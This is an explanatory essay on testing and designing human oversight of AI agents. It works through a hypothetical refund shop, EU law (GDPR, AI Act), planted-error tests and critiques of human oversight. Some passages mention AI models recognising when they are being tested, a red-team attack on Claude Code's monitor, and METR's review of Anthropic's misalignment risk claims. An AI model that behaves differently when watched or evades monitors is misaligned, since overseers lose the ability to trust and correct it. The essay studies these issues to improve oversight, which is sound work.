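The refund shop's fallback could be a short program without a language model. It would pay claims under €50 if the courier had confirmed the return within the permitted period, and send all other claims to employees. The shop should check that the fallback does not share the agent's fault. If wrong data from the courier caused the agent's errors, the program would make the same errors.

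The shop can calculate when to switch in the same way as for the cart. Suppose it wants to pay out no more than €600,000 a day, the payment service allows at most €2,000 a minute, and up to six minutes can pass between a check and a completed switch. The agent could pay another €12,000 in that time, so the monitor must switch at €588,000. If the service didn't limit the amount paid per minute, no threshold could guarantee that the daily total stays within €600,000.

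### Undoing what an agent has done

Suppose the agent pays €340 to the wrong customer, emails them that the refund is final and marks their parcel as returned. The shop then restores the agent to its state before the claim. The agent has lost its record of these actions, but the customer still has the money and the email. The restored agent might process the claim again and pay another €340.

To deal with effects outside the agent, the shop needs compensation, which means new actions that counteract the earlier ones. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this approach for databases in *Sagas* (1987). They divide a long task into steps T<sub>1</sub> to T<sub>*n*</sub>, each with a compensating step C. If the task fails after step *j*, the whole sequence is

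T<sub>1</sub>, …, T<sub>*j*</sub>, C<sub>*j*</sub>, …, C<sub>1</sub>

At the shop, employees would first correct the parcel's status, then send the customer a correction, and finally ask for the money back. To do this, the shop has to record every payment and message under a unique reference number and decide in advance how to counteract each kind of action. It also has to record which actions it has already counteracted, so that it does not reclaim the same payment twice.

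Some effects remain, because the customer has already read the email and may have thrown the goods away as a result. The shop may then have to keep its promise and bear the loss. Human approval beforehand is therefore most valuable for actions that are hard to compensate for.

*An Architecture for Requirements-driven Self-reconfiguration*, by Dalpiaz, Giorgini and Mylopoulos, describes software that supports a patient at home. After a failure, one plan compensates by reverting the effects of the failed strategy, and another finds a new way to reach the goal. Administrators can also decide to tolerate some failures, such as unwashed dishes when the patient's vital signs are good. The shop could similarly let customers keep small overpayments. Dalpiaz and colleagues caution that the success of compensation depends on the situation and is difficult to assess.

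### Handing control to an unprepared person

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in an emergency and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene.

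The operator had been looking at a phone and looked back at the road about one second before the impact. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to deal with the complacency that automation can cause.

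Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the automated system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that simpler system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the accident, Uber left Volvo's system on during tests and allowed its own system to brake in emergencies. It also put a second operator in each car and monitored operators' attention in real time. These changes put operators in a better position to intervene and made the tests less dependent on their intervention.

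Employees at the refund shop have more than a fraction of a second to act, but they could face too many claims at once. If the fallback program passes 4,000 of the day's 10,000 claims to employees and each takes four minutes to review, the shop needs about 45 people reviewing for six hours each. It should decide in advance which claims can wait. Employees should also regularly decide some claims without the agent, to keep the skills they would need to take over.

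### What a challenge requires

Customers may know things that overseers do not. For example, a customer may have a receipt from a post office whose scanner was broken. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends on relationships between people, including those between professionals who use an AI system and the people affected by their decisions.

To challenge a decision, a customer has to know that the shop has made one, that an AI agent was involved and how to appeal. The customer also needs a reason specific enough to dispute. "Your claim does not meet our policy" gives them nothing to check. The shop could write, "The courier recorded your parcel on 24 May, but the return period ended on 20 May. We would have paid if it had arrived by then." The customer could then dispute the date or the length of the return period.

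The appeal should go to an employee who can examine new evidence and order the payment. A second language model that repeats the refusal would not be enough, and neither would an employee who can only forward the complaint. If the appeal succeeds, the shop should also look for customers who had the same problem but did not appeal.

### Rights under European law

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

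The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right broadly in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a person a poor credit score, and a lender then refused them a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. So an organisation may not be able to avoid Article 22 by having a person formally accept whatever a system recommends.

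In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that Article 15 of the GDPR entitled the customer to an understandable explanation of how the assessment had used their data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it could be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result, as the shop's message about the parcel does. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

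EU institutions are negotiating changes to the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing the right in Article 22 with a list of conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions. The digital rights network EDRi objects in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A first compromise among EU governments appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

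A later draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) includes the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision. It would also clarify that a company may automate a decision even if a person could make it. The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, but *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament is not expected to agree its own until February. The existing Article 22 applies until negotiators agree and the new law takes effect.

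Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives affected people a right to an explanation, even when a human makes the final decision. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, such as those used in hiring or to assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not give the affected person a right to have the decision changed.

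Article 86 appears to apply already, but it is unclear how much people can use it before December 2027. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main obligations for the listed systems to 2 December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change. That date appears to govern Article 86, which is in a different chapter from the postponed obligations. But Article 86 depends on rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and these are among the postponed provisions. Article 26(11) separately requires organisations to tell people when they use a listed system to make or help make decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* records a grace period for this duty.

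The AI Act's list does not include ordinary refund decisions, so Article 86 would not help the shop's customers. Article 22 of the GDPR might, but a court could find that refusing a €30 refund does not affect a person significantly enough for the article to apply. Offering appeals would still benefit the shop by helping it find its agent's mistakes.

### Who appeals, and how often appeals succeed

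Some of the best figures on appeals come from US health insurance, although they cover decisions made with and without AI. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide public health cover for older and disabled people. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that in 2023 these insurers refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed.

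Appeals were rarer and less successful in the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces. KFF found that people there appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023, and that insurers reversed 44% of the decisions they reconsidered.

Medicare Advantage insurers changed about 9.6% of all refusals after an appeal (11.7% were appealed, and 81.7% of those were changed). The high success rate of appeals does not mean that 82% of all refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and some refusals were reversed because a doctor supplied missing documents. The figures also don't show how many of the unchanged refusals were wrong.

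People also differ in how likely they are to appeal. In *The Assessment Gap* (2022), Avenancio-León and Howard studied appeals against property tax valuations in Cook County, Illinois. Homeowners from racial and ethnic minorities were less likely to appeal and less likely to win if they did. When they won, they typically received smaller reductions.

Such differences could hide a violation of R3. Suppose the agent refuses 30 of 1,000 valid claims in group A and 60 of 1,000 in group B. The difference is three percentage points, which is more than R3 allows. If half of the wrongly refused customers in group A appeal but only a fifth of those in group B do, and every appeal succeeds, the shop will see 15 upheld appeals from group A and 12 from group B. It might conclude that the agent treats group A worse. A random audit of both groups would avoid this mistake.

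### The errors that appeals miss

Like complaints, appeals rarely reveal wrong payments, because the customers who benefit have no reason to object. Suppose the agent makes 50 wrong refusals and 50 wrong payments in a day. If a fifth of the wrongly refused customers appeal successfully, the shop learns of ten wrong refusals and no wrong payments. If the shop retrains the agent on only those ten cases, the agent might learn to pay more often, including when it should refuse.

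A lender finds out when a borrower it accepted fails to repay, but not whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Appeals can help it find applicants it wrongly rejected.

Appeals also miss customers who give up before making a claim, like the one with the faulty headphones, because there is no formal refusal to challenge.

### Following up an upheld appeal

Suppose the customer whose parcel arrived on 24 May appeals and points out that the shop promises 30 days for returns on its website. The reviewer finds that twelve days ago the shop extended the period from 14 to 30 days but did not update the agent's instructions. The shop pays the customer and corrects the instructions. Retraining would not help, because the model followed the instructions it received.

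The shop then searches its traces since the change for other refusals where the parcel arrived between day 15 and day 30. It finds 40 a day, or 480 in total. Only 24 of these customers appealed. The shop reopens the other 456 claims and pays those that were otherwise valid, without asking the customers to do anything.

If all 480 claims were valid, the agent wrongly refused 280 customers a week for this reason. The shop adds these errors to its records for R2. If it already knew of 450 other wrong decisions in one of those weeks, the total would rise to 730, above the limit of 700, and the verdict for that week would become "violated". The shop has to keep appeal cases separate from the random audit sample when it estimates the overall error rate, because customers chose which decisions to challenge.

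The shop also adds a monitor that compares the return period in the agent's instructions with the one on the website. Before each release, the shop tests the agent on parcels that arrive on days 14, 15, 30 and 31, which cover both the old mistake and the new limit.

Finally, the managers review the requirements. On their own, 280 wrong refusals a week are within R2's limit, so the agent could have kept refusing these customers without violating it. The managers could add a requirement that the agent apply every policy change from the day it takes effect. They could also set a deadline for deciding appeals, because the right to ask for a correction is of little use to a customer who waits three months to get it.

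## Testing the oversight itself, and what the law requires

The refund shop now has monitors, reviewers, a stop control and an appeals process, but it does not yet know whether they reduce harm to customers. It can check that each part exists or run an experiment to measure their effects.

### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares these two approaches to testing whether an organisation complies with the EU's AI Act. A checklist turns the wording of the law into items an auditor can tick. The left-hand column contains shortened versions of three of the paper's examples, and the other columns apply them to the shop.

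| Checklist item | How the shop could pass and still fail | A test of whether it works |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer knows that people tend to over-trust AI | Employees attend a talk and go on approving claims unread | Plant wrong decisions and count how many employees catch |
| The overseer has had adequate training in the system's abilities and limits | Employees learn about last year's version of the agent | Show employees new claims and ask which ones the agent is likely to get wrong |
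| There is a stop button | The button stops new claims but not payments already in the queue | Press it in a rehearsal and count the payments that still go out |

Using a checklist takes few resources and can expose gaps in oversight, such as a night shift when nobody is authorized to stop the agent. But a checklist has no clear stopping point. Langer and colleagues note that auditors could add items about the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift, and that it is unclear how often they should repeat the check.

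In an experiment, overseers watch the system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers detect faulty outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare two arrangements, such as two kinds of explanation. Experiments require money and people trained to run them. The results may not apply in another setting, and an update to the system or a change of staff may make them outdated.

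Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the result is unclear. But an arrangement that does not work can still clearly pass a checklist, as the middle column shows. A better reason to run an experiment would be the harm a missed error could do. Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible. The shop should therefore set its pass mark before it sees any results.

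### A test with planted errors

Suppose the shop takes 500 old claims whose correct outcome it has established. It replaces the agent's decision with a wrong one in 100 of them and leaves 400 correct decisions unchanged. Reviewers then judge all 500 in random order and catch 60 of the 100 planted errors.

The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of about 50% to 69% for the share of such errors that reviewers catch. The reviewers have failed if the pass mark was 70%, but the test is inconclusive if it was 60%. Catching 240 of 400 planted errors would narrow the interval to about 55% to 65%.

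The formula treats the 100 results as independent. If five employees judged 20 errors each and one of them did far worse than the rest, the interval is too narrow, and the result is weak evidence of how a sixth employee would perform.

The choice of errors matters even more. Suppose 50 of the planted errors are wrong amounts, of which reviewers catch 48, and 50 are refusals under an outdated policy, of which they catch 12. The random audits show that only a fifth of the agent's real errors are wrong amounts, while the rest come from outdated policy. The expected detection rate in real work is then

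0.2 × 96% + 0.8 × 24% = 38%

The headline figure of 60% is too high because the shop planted too many easy errors. The shop can correct for this only if its audits have found the difficult kinds. Planted errors can mislead in other ways too:

- One claim in five is wrong in the test, which may keep reviewers more alert than real work does.
- Planted claims may carry a clue, such as an old order number.
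- Reviewers who know that they are taking a test may check more carefully than usual.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), recommends using planted errors to test human oversight in a guideline that is not legally binding. The developer supplies a "forced error" mode, which the organisation using the system runs before release and in training. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the error, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one, so the test covers both detection and correction.

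AESIA wants this mode to work only in test environments, because an error planted in real use could become a real one. This restriction makes the test safer but less realistic. For an insulin pump, it is the only reasonable choice. But the shop could plant errors among real claims if the payment service held those claims until somebody had removed the error.

### Counting the harm that reviewers add

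Suppose the reviewers also overturned 20 of the 400 correct decisions, or 5%. Let π be the share of decisions that are wrong before review, H the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and F the share of correct decisions that they overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if

H × π > F × (1 − π)

If the shop had these reviewers check all 10,000 daily decisions, of which 100 are wrong, they would fix 60 errors but overturn 495 correct decisions, raising the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 535. If the same reviewers, with the same skill, checked only the 169 alarms from the monitor's stricter setting, they would fix 42 errors and introduce about 5, lowering the number of wrong decisions to about 63.

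Some errors also do more harm than others. Checking every claim would still reduce total harm if the agent's average error did more than about eight times as much damage as a wrong override, which could be true in medicine but is unlikely for refunds. Reviewers might also overturn fewer correct decisions when errors are rare, so the shop should measure F on ordinary work as well as in the test.

An experiment without planted errors can measure the net effect of review directly. For ten days, the shop randomly assigns each alarm to review or no review, and other employees later investigate all these claims thoroughly. With 845 alarms in each group and the rates above, about 350 decisions would be wrong without review and about 165 with it, including 25 that were correct until reviewers changed them. The investigation would take about 280 hours at ten minutes a claim, and the shop would have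 to correct the errors it had knowingly left in place.

### Who owes what under the AI Act

The refund agent is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk systems. Suppose the shop also buys an AI system that is on the list, which assesses customers' creditworthiness to decide who may pay in instalments. The Act calls the company that develops this system the provider and the shop the deployer.

| Article | Who owes the duty | Main content |
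|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | Provider | The system must automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor its use |
| 14, human oversight | Provider | People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use |
| 26, use | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months |
| 72, monitoring after release | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, following a written plan |
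| 73, serious incidents | Provider | Report to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident |

Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

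Under Article 26, the deployer's overseers must have competence, training, authority and support. These requirements cover much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. A deployer that has reason to think the system poses a risk must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities.

Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report a death within 10 days, and a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days. It must then investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the causes until it has told the authorities.

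Suppose the instalment system rejects every applicant from one district because of faulty address data. The provider's logging should let the shop find the pattern. The shop's overseer should reverse the rejections, and the shop should suspend the system and inform the provider. If the rejections amount to unlawful discrimination, the provider has to report a serious incident. None of these five articles specifies what share of errors overseers must catch, so the provider and the shop could disagree about whether the oversight was effective.

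### The new dates, the draft standard and the guideline

The 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the human oversight duties for the listed uses did not change. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* adds that the amendment simplifies obligations for smaller organisations. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

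The postponement covers Articles 12, 14 and 26. Articles 72 and 73, like the right to an explanation in Article 86, appear to apply already, but they have little practical effect until the postponed classification rules start. The rule that people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system already applies to the refund agent. Mills notes that this rule took effect on 2 August 2026.

European standards bodies are meant to supply the detail that Article 14 lacks. The draft standard prEN 18229-1, which AESIA listed as still under development in December 2025, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. If the European Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. If the standard requires only documents, a checklist would become the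 normal way to prove compliance.

AESIA's guideline lists 32 pieces of documentation that providers and deployers can prepare. These include a manual for the forced error mode, but no record of how many errors the reviewers caught. The guideline also sets no pass mark.

AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many, because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. That is a good reason to act before the harm occurs, but Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands the more requests they had answered, so validating every action could offer little protection at high volume. AESIA's advice to record both the system's proposal and the person's final decision is more useful, because an auditor can then see how often reviewers disagree with the system and investigate a sample of those cases.

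AESIA wrote the guideline before the amendment and planned to update it afterwards. Its recommendations on forced errors do not depend on the dates.

### An outside review of one company's claims

An organisation that tests its own oversight has an interest in passing. In October 2026, METR published an outside review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) was low. Anthropic had previously rated this risk "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

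Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR changed some wording after the company's comments but did not change its conclusions.

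METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because safeguards or training would have prevented one. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

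These conclusions are compatible because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on several separate claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe misalignment is unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm. If the first is true, the risk can be low even if the others are poorly supported.

The refund shop could be in the same position. If its agent can pay at most €50 per claim and €1,000 a day, the most it can wrongly pay out is small even if every monitor is broken. An outside reviewer could agree that the risk is low without having learned anything about the monitors. If the shop then raised the limits to €5,000 and €600,000, the reviewer's earlier agreement would not support the new limits. For the same reason, METR's judgement about the models of July does not apply to more capable ones.

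The review also tested an argument rather than the safeguards themselves. METR did not plant violations in Anthropic's systems to see whether anyone noticed, whereas Apollo Research had done so on a smaller scale when it attacked Claude Code's monitor. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, doubted parts of its reasoning, and warned that some test results were weaker evidence because models may recognise when they are being tested.

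Evaluators with wider access may still be unable to publish their evidence. METR's evaluators saw much more for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had been made, but readers cannot check the redacted evidence and have to trust METR's judgement.

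### Green's objection

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green objects that the policies rely on people to judge an algorithm's advice reliably and correct its mistakes, which people mostly cannot do. Green also argues that such policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and if something goes wrong, the official takes the blame.

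The experiments on human detection support much of the first point. Reviewers missed most silent defects in programs and most dangerous commands. But in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, people improved on a stronger AI checker when they handled only the cases where its confidence was low. People do worst when they have to review many plausible outputs quickly, and the policies Green criticises often assume this kind of work.

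The second point is harder to measure, because nobody can observe which systems an organisation would have rejected if it could not have promised human oversight. Individual cases fit the argument, such as Uber's test car, where the operator's presence helped to justify a system that did not brake hard in an emergency. Gaube and colleagues accept that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, and that oversight may sometimes be beyond people's abilities.

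### Oversight that does not rely on one person

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that individual overseers are unreliable and proposes designing institutions to account for this. Democracies limit terms of office, require officials to give reasons for their decisions, have groups make important decisions and let courts review them, because they do not assume that officials are competent and honest. Laux applies these principles to the people who oversee AI.

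There is some evidence that groups help. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, a majority vote was right more often than individuals were. The gain is limited because people tend to miss the same difficult cases. The shop's reviewers catch 96% of wrong amounts but only 24% of refusals under an outdated policy, or 38% of real errors overall. Suppose two of them judge each claim without seeing each other's answer, and their mistakes within each kind of error are independent:

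| Who can overturn a decision | Real errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 38% | 5% |
| Either of two reviewers | 54% | 9.75% |
| Two reviewers who agree | 23% | 0.25% |

A second reviewer therefore improves the results in one column but worsens those in the other. The AI Act requires the strictest version of this check for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement and border control. This protects people from wrongful identification but doesn't catch matches that the system misses.

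Laux's approach works better if the second check uses different evidence. A reviewer who compares the agent's instructions with the shop's website would find the outdated policy at once, while a second person reading the same claims might not. The proposal also leaves open how much error remains, which only a test of the whole arrangement can show.

### Proof before use, and refusal

Another reply is to require proof that the oversight works before anyone relies on it. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then review both before the agency could go ahead.

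Such tests are possible, but a single one is weak evidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried out a list of requirements and assumptions that seemed to improve detection in one study but not in the next. Attention can also decline during a session, so a one-hour test could overstate what reviewers achieve in a week. The shop would have to test its own employees on the kinds of error that occur in its own work, and repeat the test in normal use. Langer and colleagues worry that small businesses cannot afford this. A provider could do some of the testing once for all its customers, but each customer would still have to test its own staff.

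If no arrangement passes, the organisation can refuse to use the system for that task. Refusal is the best answer to Green's second point, because the organisation can then no longer use human oversight as an excuse. It is less certain that organisations will refuse when it costs them money. Anthropic did discard three days of training when a model behaved suspiciously. But the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin objects that the third version of the company's safety policy drops its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

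The AI Act prohibits providers from selling a high-risk system that people cannot oversee effectively. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, however, the provider assesses its own compliance before release, and an outside authority might not examine the system until something has gone wrong.

Refusing to use the agent also has a downside for the people affected, since the employees who would replace it make mistakes too. The shop should compare the employees' error rate with that of the agent and its reviewers working together. It can also refuse to use the agent for only some claims. If reviewers cannot reliably judge claims about damaged electronics, employees can decide those from the start, while the agent keeps handling the clothing returns it can settle with a courier's receipt.
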